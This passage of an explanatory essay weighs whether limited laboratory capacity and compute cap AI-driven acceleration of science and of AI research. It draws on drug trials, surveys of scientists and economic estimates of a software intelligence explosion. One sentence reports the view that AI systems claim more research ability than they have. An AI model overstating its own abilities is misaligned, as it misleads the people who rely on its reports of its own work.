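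Optimists can cite AlphaFold, which replaced a laboratory procedure with a calculation, but it depended on experimental data that Duraisamy guesses took 100,000 years of PhD work to collect.

### Developing a drug

A new drug must pass through a series of stages, most of which involve giving it to living things and waiting. The table shows roughly how long each stage usually takes, along with the progress of rentosertib, a drug for a disease that gradually scars the lungs.

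| Stage | Question | Usual length | Rentosertib |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discovery, cell and animal tests | Which molecule might work? | Three to six years | AI helped choose the target and design the molecule |
| Phase 1 | Is it safe in people? | Several months | Completed |
| Phase 2 | Does it seem to work, and at what dose? | Several months to two years | 71 patients, 12 weeks of treatment |
| Phase 3 | Does it work in a larger group? | One to four years | 320 patients planned, 52 weeks of treatment |
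| Approval | Do the benefits outweigh the risks? | About a year | Late 2029 to late 2030 if all goes well |

Gaps between the stages often bring the total to ten years or more.

So far AI has saved time mainly in the first stage. Blekhman's *Why AI will not speed up science (yet)* describes two systems that propose hypotheses and analyse data, Google's Co-Scientist and Robin, from the non-profit laboratory FutureHouse. Both did in hours what normally takes a research team weeks or months, and Robin identified a candidate treatment for a common cause of blindness. Early users of a newer FutureHouse system, Kosmos, estimated that it does six months of research in a day. These systems save time on reading, planning and analysis, but the candidate treatment still has to go through trials.

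Most of the possible gains in the trials themselves have yet to happen. *Agentic Economies for Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (2026) suggests that AI could ease the shortage of trial participants by searching health records for suitable patients, which staff now do largely by hand.

Suppose a drug takes twelve years to develop, four before the first human dose and eight after it. If AI cuts the first four years to one, development takes nine years and is 1.33 times as fast. If the early work takes no time, development is 1.5 times as fast.

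AI helped create the drug rentosertib, but testing it in patients still takes years. Its developer, Insilico Medicine, used AI to pick out a protein called TNIK, which researchers had never linked to the kind of lung scarring the drug treats, and then to generate a molecule that blocks it. In the Phase 2 trial, according to Excélsior's *Medicamento descubierto por IA entra en ensayo de Fase III*, patients on the best-performing dose could breathe out 98 millilitres more air after 12 weeks, while those on a placebo could breathe out 20 millilitres less. Insilico Medicine's *Insilico Initiates Phase III Clinical Trial for Rentosertib* (2026) describes the larger Phase 3 trial, in which patients take the drug for a year. The first patient received a dose in September 2026. The lead investigator expects approval to take three to four years from the start of Phase 3 "under favorable conditions"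 (Insilico Medicine, 2026).

The treatment takes only one of those years. The rest is spent enrolling 320 patients at 47 centres, waiting for the last of them to finish, analysing the results and getting approval. If everything except the 52 weeks of treatment took no time, this final stretch would be three to four times as fast. That speedup is an upper limit, but it means biology accounts for at most a third of the remaining wait.

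AI could also help without shortening any trial, by raising the share of drugs that succeed. Most drugs that enter human trials fail. If one candidate in ten succeeds today and AI raises that to two in ten, the same hospitals and patients would yield twice as many new drugs. Each drug would take as long to reach patients as before, but after a delay of several years the field would progress twice as fast. Whether AI-designed drugs succeed more often is still an open question, and rentosertib will provide only one result.

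Success against one disease also adds little to the average lifespan. Jones points out that people depend on many organs and can die if any one fails, so living much longer would require progress against cancer, heart disease, dementia and several other conditions at once.

### Mathematics, which needs no laboratory

AI proved major open results in mathematics and theoretical computer science in 2026, but nothing similar happened in biology. In *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments*, Peter Hall describes mathematicians who find AI solving open problems and competing for the credit, while biologists and chemists are still waiting for it to have much effect.

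We would expect this contrast if experiments are a bottleneck. A proof needs no cells or patients, and a program such as Lean can check it automatically once someone has written it in a formal language. *Agentic Economies for Autonomous Scientific Discovery* argues that such checking removed a critical bottleneck in theoretical computer science, and that other sciences will speed up at different rates depending on how far they can automate their own checking. Duraisamy similarly guesses that AI could handle 90% of what slows down pure mathematics and 30% of what slows down commercial aviation. By Amdahl's law, this would limit the speedups to 10 times and about 1.4 times.

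But laboratories are not the only difference between mathematics and biology. Because a computer can check whether a proof is correct, developers can train AI on an almost endless supply of problems with reliable answers, so AI may be better at thinking about mathematics than about cells. Data also make a difference. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) finds that the clearest breakthroughs cluster in fields with good existing data, including experimental fields such as structural biology and materials science. Weather forecasting does not fit a simple division into fields with and without experiments either. AI now forecasts the weather well a few days ahead, but Duraisamy stresses that this became possible only after more than 50 years of work on simulations and sensor data.

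The contrast suggests that abundant AI can move a field quickly when thinking and checking can both run on a computer. It doesn't show how much of biology's slower progress comes from experiments and how much from weaker AI. A cleaner comparison would give the same AI to biologists with ample laboratory capacity and to biologists with very little.

Mathematics may be developing its own bottleneck. According to Sina's *MIT、谷歌发布重磅报告* (2026), the mathematician Terence Tao has warned that a shortage of proofs is giving way to a surplus that people struggle to digest. A program can confirm in seconds that a proof is correct, but mathematicians still need time to understand it and connect it to the rest of the subject. How much this slows mathematics depends on whether people must understand one proof before the next can be found. If AI can build on its own results, the limits of human understanding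 will restrict what people get out of mathematics more than they restrict mathematical progress.

### What scientists report

In *AI in Science* (2026), Codreanu, Imas and colleagues surveyed 637 scientists in the United States and Britain about their use of AI. On average it saved them nearly seven hours a week, about a sixth of a 45-hour week. They put much of that time back into research. According to Sina, nearly three tenths went into producing more, about a fifth into running experiments and collecting data, and another fifth into harder problems.

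About 41% of the scientists said their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown, while about 25% said it had shrunk. About 44% said their main bottleneck had moved to a later stage of research over the previous two years. When asked what held them back most, 24% chose physical experiments and data collection, the most common answer. In the physical sciences and engineering, 30% chose it.

AI has also created work, because people have to check its output. Among those who saved time, 46% spent more than a quarter of the time saved on checking. In *The Next Bottleneck in AI for Science* (Gamble, 2026), Mihai Codreanu says the amount of time checking took was one of the findings that surprised him most. It took longest in health and the life sciences, where checking a prediction often means doing the experiment.

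Scientists are well placed to report how they spend their week and what they are waiting for, but less able to judge how fast they would work without AI. The survey had no comparison group to measure that difference. The researchers also recruited participants through online panels, which may have attracted frequent users of AI.

The backlog is the most suggestive finding but also the easiest to misread, because ideas pile up whenever they become easier to produce, even if laboratories are testing more of them than before. Codreanu told Gamble that the study did not measure the quality of the waiting hypotheses, though he suspects that many are worth testing. A laboratory that still runs ten tests a month, but picks them from a longer and better list, has a bigger backlog and probably makes more discoveries. Counts of finished experiments and confirmed results from before and after each laboratory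 adopted AI would be much better evidence.

Records of what scientists ask AI to do don't depend on memory. In *Science at the Frontier*, Liao, Shan and Chatterji (2026) analysed over half a million messages that 1,819 academics sent to ChatGPT, and found that reading and writing made up more than half of the average scientist's use. In the Gemini conversations that Codreanu and colleagues examined, the largest category was data analysis and modelling, at about 42%. The main use differs between the two studies, but in both it is desk work. Chatbot logs could hardly record anything else, so they can't establish how much laboratory work remains. Of the scientists who answered a survey for the ChatGPT study, 98% expected AI to speed up discovery in their field, which is some evidence that people who use it heavily don't regard the laboratory as an absolute barrier.

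### Getting more out of each experiment

Better thinking can raise experiment throughput, the number of informative experiments a field completes in a given time, without any new laboratories. In Sina's example, a group used to have 10 promising ideas a month and could test 8. AI raises the number of ideas to 100, but the group can test only 10. Suppose that one idea in ten is correct. The group would make one discovery a month on average if it picked its tests at random, and ten if the AI ranked the ideas perfectly. How much the group gains from the extra ideas therefore depends on how good the ranking is.

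In *Google on how AI will extend researchers* (Buntz, 2025), Annalisa Pawlosky, who works on Co-Scientist, says the constraint is beginning to shift from running experiments to choosing which ones to run. A reader of Blekhman's essay proposed checking whether an AI chooses well by testing a few low-ranked candidates alongside the top ones and comparing how many of each work. This would cost little and would measure the AI's choices against experimental results, whereas most evaluations compare its ranking with experts' opinions.

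The most impressive gain is in protein design. The biochemist David Baker and his team used AI to design proteins that attach to a chosen target, such as a spot on a virus. *Introductory Notes* (2026), an essay in the journal *Dædalus*, reports that the share of designs that worked in the laboratory rose by orders of magnitude over earlier methods. If the success rate rises from one in a thousand to one in ten, a laboratory needs about 10 tests for each working protein instead of 1,000, so better thinking has the same effect on that step as a hundred times more laboratory capacity. But attaching to a target is an early requirement for a drug, and a protein that meets it must still go through the same trials as any other.

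Gains in particle physics have been smaller. Without machine learning, some measurements of how the Higgs boson decays would have needed between 15% and 125% more data to be equally sensitive, according to a review cited by Physics World. Better analysis had the same effect as running the accelerator for 1.15 to 2.25 times as long. The figures predate today's AI systems, but they are still useful because they measure how much experimental data better analysis can replace, which very few studies do.

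Automated laboratories make experiments cheaper and faster. In July 2026 the US National Science Foundation gave Northwestern University $20 million for the DREAM Cloud Lab. Researchers will specify remotely what a protein should do, AI will design candidates, machines will make and test them, and the results will go back to the AI. The laboratory plans to make and test more than 300,000 proteins in four years, or about 200 a day. Sina reports that Anthropic has also set up a biology laboratory to connect its Claude models more directly to experiments.

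James Zou, a biomedical data scientist at Stanford, told Peter Hall that automation still works mainly for some chemistry experiments and becomes much harder with animals. Existing automated laboratories can also be too expensive to use. Simulation also gets harder as experiments become more complex, because it needs more complex models, and the data to train them are hard to get. Automation and simulation both work best on experiments that were already fairly quick.

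Stopping failing trials sooner could help even when experiments are slow. Suppose nine in ten trials fail and all trials take equally long. If researchers could spot and stop every failing trial at the halfway point, they would free 45% of their capacity, enough to run 1.8 times as many trials. They would need early signs of failure that doctors trust. Insilico already uses software to predict the outcomes of its trials, but researchers would need results from many finished trials to test such predictions usefully.

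One case from 2026 shows how practical limits can constrain AI-generated research ideas. Infobae's *La IA ya propone las ideas de los científicos* (2026), drawing on a report in *Nature*, describes how Anna Pertl, a doctoral student, asked Co-Scientist for ways to attack MYC, a protein involved in most cancers. She and a colleague first spent nearly an hour correcting the system, which had mistaken the target for the drug. Overnight it read more than 700 papers, came up with 108 strategies and rejected 107 of them. The remaining one was an idea her group had never considered. Weeks later Pertl repeated the request, specifying the time and money available for a doctorate, and got no viable hypothesis.

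This is a single anecdote, and a better system might have found something affordable. Still, the AI had enough ideas and reading time, but none of its ideas fit the budget. The hour of corrections also shows that good thinking still took time.

The measured gains range from about 15% to a hundredfold or more, depending on the task. The large gains come from steps where tests are quick, results are clear and AI has plenty of past data to learn from. Such experiments were probably not the worst bottlenecks before AI. AI may also be drawing scientists towards them, since nearly half of those Codreanu and colleagues surveyed said it encouraged safer, more incremental projects in their own work.

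### Limits set by nature and limits set by rules

Much of the waiting in biomedical research is administrative. Blekhman lists ethics reviews, legal agreements between universities, visas for foreign trainees, grants that take 12 to 18 months from application to award, and peer review that can take years. Other delays are biological and can't be removed by changing the rules, such as breeding mice with the right genes or waiting for them to grow old.

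| Delay | Cause | What could shorten it |
|---|---|---|
| Growing cells, breeding mice | Nature | A different test that needs neither |
| Waiting for animals to age | Nature | Early signs that predict the later result |
| Queues for instruments | Money and organisation | More instruments, better scheduling |
| Ethics and safety approval | Rules | Protocols approved in advance |
| Grant decisions | Rules | A shorter funding cycle |
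| A year of treatment in a trial | Nature and rules | Early results that regulators accept as proof |

The last row is a mixture because the length of the trial depends both on how fast patients' lungs deteriorate and on how long regulators require a drug to be seen slowing the decline. Rentosertib already looked promising after 12 weeks. The year-long trial is meant to test whether the benefit lasts and holds up in more people, and a regulator could reasonably insist on that however clever the drug's designer was.

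Reorganising a laboratory can remove some of the delay in experiments. Capable, a San Francisco start-up, announced a laboratory that goes from an AI's drug design to experimental data in 24 hours. Only one of the platform's six parts is the AI that designs drugs. To reach that speed, the company built its own animal facility, obtained approval for its protocols in advance and kept veterinarians on standby. Blekhman concludes that the speedup came from reorganising the laboratory rather than from AI. That seems right in this case, though working out the reorganisation also took cognitive labour. The 24-hour turnaround is possible only for effects that appear within a day.

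Blekhman estimates, for the sake of argument, that reading the literature and generating hypotheses take up 5% of a project's time. Doing both a hundred times faster would then shorten the project by just under 5%. Faster funding could save far more time. If a three-year project starts after a 15-month wait for its grant, cutting the wait to one month shortens the total from 51 months to 37.

AI could do some of the work behind such delays, since reviewing a grant application or an ethics form is mostly reading and judgement. But for much of the 15 months, an application is waiting for a deadline or a meeting. Faster review by AI would shorten that wait only if the funder agreed to decide sooner.

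## Does computing power play the part of experiments in AI research?

AI research experiments run on computers, so they don't require growing cells or recruiting patients. To test whether a change improves a model, a researcher usually trains one model with the change and one without it, then compares them. The scarce physical input is research compute, the computing power a company uses for such experiments rather than for serving customers.

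Economists have studied this question more closely for AI than for other kinds of research, partly because the inputs are fairly easy to separate. Companies pay people to think of ideas, and they buy or rent chips to test them. AI research can also speed itself up, because better software lets the same chips run more AI researchers, who then improve the software again. If this loop kept accelerating without any new chips, it would be called a software intelligence explosion. It would not have to wait for new chip plants or lithography machines, but it would still need experiments, and Forethought considers a shortage of computing power the best objection to this scenario.

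### A ceiling borrowed from manufacturing

The best-known version of the objection is in Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett's essay for Epoch AI, *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D*. They argue that AI research needs both thinking and experimental data, which are probably complements. They know of no good estimate of σ for AI research, so they use 0.7, the estimate for US manufacturing in Oberfield and Raval's working paper. At that value, they write, a software explosion would fizzle out before software became ten times as efficient.

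The essay doesn't derive this limit, but the usual formulas give something similar. With equal weights on thinking and computing power, a σ of 0.7 limits research effort to five or six times today's level. Ideas also get harder to find as software improves. If software efficiency doubles each time the total research done so far doubles, and effort stays at six times today's level, progress would slow to today's pace once software was six times as efficient, and would then keep slowing. If each doubling of research instead doubled efficiency twice, progress would return to today's pace after a 36-fold improvement. Epoch AI's limit therefore depends on how quickly ideas get harder to find as well as on σ.

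Epoch AI also notes that, among the software fields it has studied, AI has had both the fastest growth in computing power for experiments and the fastest progress, with each multiplying by three or four a year. This suggests that experiments matter, but it doesn't show how far thinking could replace them. Epoch AI's other argument is that software libraries and AI coding tools have automated much of programming without dramatically accelerating research. But programming is only part of the work, so this argument has the same weakness as the one about matrix calculations in economics. Epoch AI admits that all this evidence is of low quality and that σ could be 1 or more in AI research.

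### Can better algorithms supply the missing experiments?

Tom Davidson, who wrote Forethought's reply, thinks AI research differs from manufacturing in several ways that weaken the bottleneck. One is that progress in AI reduces the computing power that experiments need. When algorithms become twice as efficient, the same chips can train twice as many models of a given ability. The number of experiments can then grow along with the amount of thinking, even if the number of chips stays the same.

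Better algorithms could speed up research considerably by letting the same chips run more experiments. With ρ = −0.4 and equal weights on thinking and experiments, a thousandfold increase in thinking from AI makes research 4.9 times as fast if the number of experiments stays the same, and 39 times as fast if better algorithms increase that number tenfold.

The gain depends on whether experiments with models of a fixed ability remain useful. Researchers may instead need near-frontier experiments, which are close in size to the largest training runs and each use, say, 1% of a laboratory's computing power. If a company uses better algorithms to build more capable models rather than to build the same models with less computing power, its researchers can't run more near-frontier experiments than before.

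Davidson answers that experiments near the size of the largest training runs have already become scarcer without slowing progress in algorithms. Over the past ten years, the largest runs have grown much faster than the world's supply of computing power for AI, so the world can run fewer experiments near that size.

This is good evidence against the idea that progress needs a fixed number of large experiments worldwide, but weaker evidence about any one company, because the leading companies own a growing share of the world's AI chips. A leading laboratory may therefore be able to run as many near-frontier experiments as it could ten years ago. The number of researchers has also risen, which may have hidden some of the effect. Ho and Whitfill (2025), in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, consider the evidence for a constant rate of software improvement quite weak.

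Small experiments can also give the wrong answer. An AI researcher interviewed for Forethought gave the example of training a model on people's ratings of its answers. This works for GPT-3 and GPT-4 but might not have improved the much smaller GPT-1 or GPT-2, so a laboratory that tested the method only on small models could have abandoned it.

Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* suggests that such cases may matter a great deal. Much of the measured gain in efficiency might come from a handful of changes that help more as training runs get larger. If so, part of what looks like software progress results from growing computing power, and would slow if the supply of chips stopped growing. The article also suggests that most software progress may come from better data. That could support either side, because AI can write some kinds of training data itself but has to collect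 others from the physical world.

### Are the implied top speeds too low?

Davidson also considers whether the limits implied by estimates of ρ from the wider economy are plausible. Those estimates imply that even trillions of superintelligent researchers could speed up AI software progress only 2 to 100 times. He finds a limit below 10 implausible and one below 30 rather implausible, because such researchers could run smaller experiments, stop unpromising ones early, optimise every layer of the software and come up with much better ideas. He argues that a washing-machine factory has less to gain from this kind of optimisation and no equivalent of a smaller experiment.

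On this basis he thinks ρ is most likely between −0.2 and 0. But he assumes equal weights for thinking and computing power, while Ho and Whitfill estimate that computing makes up 59% to 75% of research spending in leading AI companies. Giving computing a weight of two thirds lowers the ceilings considerably.

| ρ | Ceiling if computing's weight is 1/2 | Ceiling if computing's weight is 2/3 |
|---|---|---|
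| −0.4 | about 6 | 2.8 |
| −0.2 | 32 | 7.6 |
| −0.1 | about 1,000 | 58 |

With the higher weight, the lower end of Davidson's preferred range gives a top speed that he considers implausibly low. He could reply that ρ must then be closer to zero, but that argument rests on his judgement of what superintelligent researchers could do, which he formed partly by talking to AI researchers. A sceptic can accept the lower top speed instead, an option Davidson acknowledges and thinks is worth exploring.

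He also points out that thinking can in principle replace computing power completely, since enough AI researchers could work through a neural network's arithmetic in their heads. He offers this only as a toy example. AI researchers themselves run on chips, so simulating an experiment this way would take far more computing power than running it directly.

### Does only one route have to be open?

Davidson's last argument is that AI can improve in several ways, so the bottleneck objection succeeds only if a shortage of computing power blocks all of them. With abundant thinking, researchers might extrapolate from small experiments, write better training data, or build better scaffolding, the software that lets a model use tools and work through long tasks.

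Suppose a fifth of today's progress comes from work with ρ = 0 and the rest from work with ρ = −0.4. A thousand times more thinking would make the first kind 32 times as fast and the second 4.9 times as fast, so overall progress would be about ten times as fast. Over time, most progress would come from the first kind, which is less constrained.

That result assumes that the open route keeps yielding improvements. If better scaffolding can make a model only twice as useful, abundant researchers would soon find that improvement and then have to return to the slower work. The routes may also depend on each other. For example, researchers might not know whether a new data set is useful until they have trained a large model on it. Davidson's argument is therefore stronger for the first months of an acceleration than for later periods.

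Overall, he puts the chance of a software intelligence explosion at 10% to 40%, allowing for bottlenecks. He defines such an explosion as a 100,000-fold rise in effective training compute (computing power multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms) within a year and without more hardware. He isn't sure that he and Epoch AI disagree about the outcome.

### Four companies, two opposite results

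AI companies' spending can be used to estimate σ directly. Computing has become much cheaper relative to researchers' pay, and a company's response should depend on how well computing and researchers can replace each other. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, collected 27 yearly observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. For each company and year, they estimated the number of employees, average pay, the computing power used for research and the cost of renting chips.

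One estimate of how easily thinking and computing power can replace each other rests on the assumption that each company divides its budget to do its research as cheaply as possible. If computing then becomes 1% cheaper relative to pay, the company will use σ% more computing per employee. The resulting estimate of σ is 2.58, which would make thinking and computing power strong substitutes, with no ceiling on how much extra thinking could speed up research.

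Whitfill and Wu then repeated the calculation with near-frontier experiments as the input instead of raw computing power, and estimated σ at −0.10. A negative elasticity is impossible in their model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. An elasticity of zero would mean that extra thinking is useless without more large experiments.

The two calculations can lead to opposite interpretations of the same behaviour. Suppose a company's staff and pay stay the same while computing falls to a tenth of its earlier price and the largest training runs become a hundred times larger. The company also uses a hundred times as much computing for research. A near-frontier experiment now needs a hundred times as much computing at a tenth of the price, so it costs ten times as much as before.

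| What the company is buying | Change in price | Change in amount per employee | Implied σ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computing power | Ten times cheaper | 100 times as much | 2 |
| Near-frontier experiments | Ten times dearer | None | 0 |

In the first row, the company bought far more computing after it became cheaper, which suggests that it was replacing thinking with computing. In the second row, it bought just as many experiments after their price rose tenfold, which suggests that it could not do without them.

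Whitfill and Wu say the first calculation has somewhat better data. But if that calculation described research correctly, accounting for the size of training runs should not have changed the estimate of σ, and the estimate changed completely. They do not consider either result decisive.

The main problem is that Whitfill and Wu had no data on how much computing each company used for research. According to a press report, OpenAI spent a third as much on research computing as on training in 2024, and Whitfill and Wu applied that ratio to every company and year. This fixes the number of near-frontier experiments each company could run, so the data can't show what happens when that number changes. They warn that the second estimate could be "badly wrong" for this reason.

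Other figures are also rough. The employee counts include people who don't do research, much of the pay data comes from job advertisements and similar sources, and the choice of chips in each year involves guesswork. Using only data from 2020 onwards lowers the first estimate from 2.58 to 1.49.

Adjusting computing prices for better algorithms, which get more out of each unit of computing, lowers the estimate of σ further, to 0.89. The adjusted price has fallen more, so the same increase in computing implies a lower σ. This elasticity corresponds to a ρ of −0.12, well within Davidson's preferred range. The margin of error still includes 1, so even this estimate can't establish whether there is a ceiling.

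### Evidence from computer vision

Besiroglu, Emery-Xu and Thompson (2022), in *Economic impacts of AI-augmented R&D*, used research results instead of company budgets. They studied 136 models that classify images or find objects in them, and measured how much each one improved on the models its paper compared it with. They estimated the computing power used for each model from its paper. To measure each research team's ability, they trained a neural network to summarise its members' publication records in a single number that predicted how well their work would do.

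In the combined data, 1% more computing power was associated with 0.15% to 0.18% faster progress, and 1% more scientific ability with 0.28% to 0.30% faster progress. At those rates, doubling computing power would speed up progress by 11% to 13%, and doubling scientific ability would speed it up by 21% to 23%.

Besiroglu and colleagues assume a σ of 1 in their main estimates. They tested that assumption separately and found values tightly clustered around 1, which is closer to Davidson's view than to Epoch AI's. However, their test uses an approximation that is most accurate when σ is close to 1, and it may be unreliable over the very wide range of computing power in their data. They also counted only the computing used for each published model, leaving out the failed experiments that preceded it.

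Their results imply that a laboratory in this field should spend 29% to 44% of its research budget on computing, well below the two thirds that Ho and Whitfill give for leading AI companies. If σ were exactly 1 and nothing else had changed, the share should have stayed the same. If the share rose as computing became cheaper, that would suggest a σ above 1, but the two figures come from different kinds of work, and training a large language model may need more computing.

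### Five researchers imagine 900 times the thinking

Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* (2025) reports interviews from March 2024 with five current or former employees of leading AI companies. The interviewers asked them to imagine that 30 AI copies replaced each person at their company, with the same skills but thinking 30 times as fast. This gave the company 900 times as much cognitive labour. Computing power for experiments kept growing at its usual rate, and the copies ran on separate chips.

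| Researcher | Speed-up of one past project | Speed-up of AI progress overall |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.5 times | 1.5 to 3 times, depending on the period |
| 2 | 2 to 10 times | 3.3 times |
| 3 | 8 to 11 times, possibly much more | 20 times |
| 4 | 10 times | 10 times for the next three years' progress, about 3 times for the next ten years' |
| 5 | No estimate | 3 times for three years' progress, 5 to 10 times for ten years' |

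Most of them named the time and computing power needed for experiments as the main constraint. One said experiments were already waiting for chips. Yet none of them thought more thinking would be useless. Forethought summarises their estimates of overall progress as 2 to 20 times today's pace.

That range covers nearly all the disputed values of ρ. If thinking and computing have equal weights, a 900-fold rise in thinking makes research twice as fast at ρ = −1, ten times as fast at ρ = −0.2 and 20 times as fast at ρ = −0.07. If computing has a weight of two thirds, research becomes less than ten times as fast even at ρ = 0.

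The researchers disagreed most about how much more a laboratory could get out of its experiments. Researcher 5 thought that eliminating every bug would speed up the experimental part of a project by 5%, while researchers 3 and 4 estimated a speedup of two to five times. Estimates of the speedup from running experiments at a smaller scale wherever possible ranged from 5% to ten times. One interviewee thought good researchers already chose their experiments almost as well as anyone could. Another suspected that a few experiments provide most of the value, and that abundant thinking could therefore greatly increase the number of valuable ones.

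Some AI work needed little computing power. One researcher said that fine-tuning, which adapts an existing model to a particular use, depended more on skilled people than on chips. This supports Davidson's argument about several routes to better AI, though nobody estimated how far AI could improve through fine-tuning alone.

The interviewers chose five people from their own professional networks, so the sample is small and selective. Forethought thinks the interviewees best represent researchers who expect fairly rapid progress. The interviewees were also imagining copies of today's staff, not AIs with better judgement than any human. But computing power kept growing in their scenario, so they didn't directly estimate what would happen with a fixed supply of chips.

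### The loop on a fixed stock of chips

Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be* models that case. It assumes that half of recent AI progress came from more computing power and half from better software, which includes data and training methods. It then holds computing power constant after AI takes over AI research. As software improves, the same chips provide proportionally more thinking, but the computing power for experiments doesn't increase.

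Whether such a loop accelerates depends on r, the number of times software efficiency doubles when the total research done so far doubles. Whitfill and Wu worked out the conditions for a similar model:

- If σ is above 1, thinking can eventually carry research by itself, and progress accelerates if r is above 1.
- If σ is exactly 1, twice the thinking produces less than twice the research effort. With a weight of two thirds on computing, effort rises by only 26%, so progress accelerates only if r is above 3.
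- If σ is below 1, research effort approaches a ceiling while ideas keep getting harder to find, so progress eventually slows down. It could keep accelerating only if ideas became easier to find instead.

A bottleneck can therefore prevent an explosion even in the Cobb-Douglas case, which has no ceiling. Ho and Whitfill's central estimates of r are 1.89 for language models and 1.26 for computer vision, both high enough for an explosion if thinking were the only input. Dividing them by three to account for scarce experiments gives 0.63 and 0.42, which are too low. But Davidson considers the returns "comfortably good enough" for an explosion if ρ is 0, so the two sides disagree about more than the value of ρ.

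If better algorithms reduce the compute needed for experiments as fast as they reduce the compute needed for thinking, each doubling of software efficiency doubles both inputs. Progress then accelerates if r is above 1, whatever the value of σ. So whether small or fixed-ability experiments remain informative may matter more than σ, the elasticity that most of the debate has been about.

In October 2026, Tadepalli separated two kinds of progress that most earlier models had combined. Efficiency is how much research an AI does per unit of computing, and capability is the share of research tasks it can do. More of one can't make up for too little of the other, so an explosion requires both to improve fast enough.

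Tadepalli estimated a version of r for efficiency and another for capability. Efficiency has grown slightly faster than the research workforce, which gives an r of 1.07, with a 95% range of 0.45 to 2.52. He measured capability by the length of the software tasks that AI can complete, which gives an r of 3.45, with a range of 0.60 to 8.22. Both values of r exceeded 1 in 49% of his simulations, but he stresses that the inputs are too uncertain to treat this as the probability of an explosion.

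The model also leaves out the computing power that experiments need. Since efficiency is barely above the threshold, even a mild shortage of experiments could matter. If Ho and Whitfill's factor of three applied here, the central estimate would fall to 0.36 and the top of its range to 0.84. Experiments that need less computing power could cancel some or all of that reduction.

### Testing the bottleneck directly

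Abundant thinking can make up for scarce experiments only if the AI chooses its experiments well. A model that overrates its own ideas will waste experiments testing them, however many ideas it has. In an October 2026 article for Epoch AI, David Owen and Lynette Bye answered "Not yet, but it will claim otherwise" to the question of whether AI can automate AI research.

Ho and Whitfill propose giving researchers randomly chosen computing budgets and comparing how much each group improves the software. The budgets would have to differ widely to estimate ρ well. With equal weights, the speed of research halves when it loses two thirds of its computing power if ρ = −1, or three quarters if ρ = 0, and these two cases would be hard to tell apart. Ho and Whitfill also suggest checking how often improvements found in small training runs still work in large ones. Only a few companies have enough computing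 power to run this second test at the largest scale.

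## Would AI researchers without bodies face bottlenecks that humans never faced?

A disembodied AI researcher can do any research work possible through a computer, but it has no hands or robots of its own. This hardly matters in AI research, where the experiments run on chips, but in chemistry, biology and engineering somebody has to handle the materials. Some people therefore expect AI to face a bottleneck that human researchers never faced. Every human scientist has two hands, and universities and companies have added laboratories as they added scientists. AI could increase the amount of thinking a thousandfold without adding any hands or laboratories.

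MacAskill and Moorhouse estimate in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* that the world has roughly ten million working researchers. A thousandfold increase in thinking would be like having ten billion researchers, more than the world's population, sharing the hands and equipment of today's ten million.

AI would raise the ratio of thinking to physical inputs to an unprecedented level. In US research, that ratio fell over the half-century to 2019 as capital per researcher grew, and AI would raise it by much more than it fell.

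Human researchers, however, have long directed other people to do hands-on work. The head of a large laboratory may not have held a pipette for years. In Luis Alvarez's group at Berkeley, physicists designed the experiments while other people searched the photographs for particle tracks.

Particle physics has more theories than its accelerators can test, so it is also the nearest thing to a precedent for a high ratio of thinking to experiments. More theorising has not replaced the measurements. But theorists are an imperfect model for AI, which could also work on making accelerators cheaper.

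### Intelligence saturation

Kording and Marinescu (2025), in *(Artificial) Intelligence Saturation and the Future of Work*, give the most explicit argument for a severe bottleneck. Kording, a neuroscientist, and Marinescu, a labour economist, borrow from robotics the idea of an effector, which is anything that changes the physical world, such as an arm or the shovel of an excavator. They argue that intelligence makes effectors less wasteful, but once all the waste is gone, the effectors are working at their physical limits and more intelligence adds nothing. They call this intelligence saturation. Their newspaper-style essay, *The key detail everyone’s getting wrong about AI and the economy*, gives the example of a baseball batter, who even with an infinitely clever brain would still miss balls that were out of reach or too fast.

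Their model divides production into an intelligence sector, which covers everything people can do remotely, and a physical sector, which covers work that requires a body on site. Surgery counts as physical, however much thought it takes. The two sectors' outputs are complements and combine in the same kind of average as before, so if physical output stays fixed, total output has a ceiling no matter how fast AI grows.

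Nobody has measured ρ for these two sectors, so Kording and Marinescu borrow a σ of 0.6 from US manufacturing, which makes ρ about −0.67. They set the weight on the physical sector at 0.2 for illustration. If both sectors start at 1 and only intelligence grows, output levels off at about 11 times its starting level. They also try values of ρ from −1 to −0.1. With the same weight, output levels off at 5 times its starting level when ρ is −1, and at nearly ten million times when ρ is −0.1. More intelligence eventually stops raising output in both cases, but the limit would be noticeable soon only when ρ is −1.

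Their evidence for saturation is mostly indirect. A famous study that followed children with an IQ above 140 rejected two future Nobel laureates because their scores were too low, but that may reflect the test as much as intelligence. At its peak in the 1990s and 2000s, information technology added at most one percentage point a year to economic growth. This is far less than the growth in computing power might suggest, though it is a lot for an economy that grows by 2% or 3%. Research productivity has been falling, which could also mean that ideas are getting harder to find, and that would slow research even with unlimited laboratories.

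Applying the model to research requires a further step, because the model represents innovation only indirectly, through the amount of AI and the share of tasks AI can do. Saturation applies to a given set of effectors, such as a batter's arms, which no amount of thought can lengthen. But much research aims to make better effectors, and scientists keep improving their instruments. A reader of the essay objected that AI could design robots. In the paper, Kording and Marinescu accept that robots might take over much physical work, but they expect some tasks to stay with people because of cost or regulation, and those tasks would then be the bottleneck.

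### Hardware and software

Growiec, Jabłońska and Parteka (2024), in *Hardware and Software*, reach a similar division by starting from physics. Producing anything takes physical action, which needs energy, and instructions, which are information. They call the sources of physical action (muscles, machines and computers) hardware, and the sources of instructions (human cognitive work and computer programs) software. Machines can replace muscles and programs can replace human thinking, but instructions cannot replace physical action. The same holds for research in their framework, where laboratory equipment and manual work are hardware, and scientists' ideas and computer code are software.

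On this view, plentiful thinking and scarce hardware would be a return to conditions before the industrial revolution. Hardware then consisted of human muscle and a more or less fixed amount of land, so even unlimited knowledge could not have raised output per worker past a certain level. Engines removed that limit, and human thinking became the scarce input. Growiec and colleagues expect AI to make thinking plentiful and hardware, especially computing power, scarce again.

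They also measured how much the ratio has changed. In the US economy between 1968 and 2019, software grew by 3.5% a year and hardware by 1.8%, so software per unit of hardware rose about 2.3-fold. When they allowed for jobs becoming less manual, the rise was nearly fivefold. Both figures depend on an assumed rate of technological progress, but both are far below a thousandfold.

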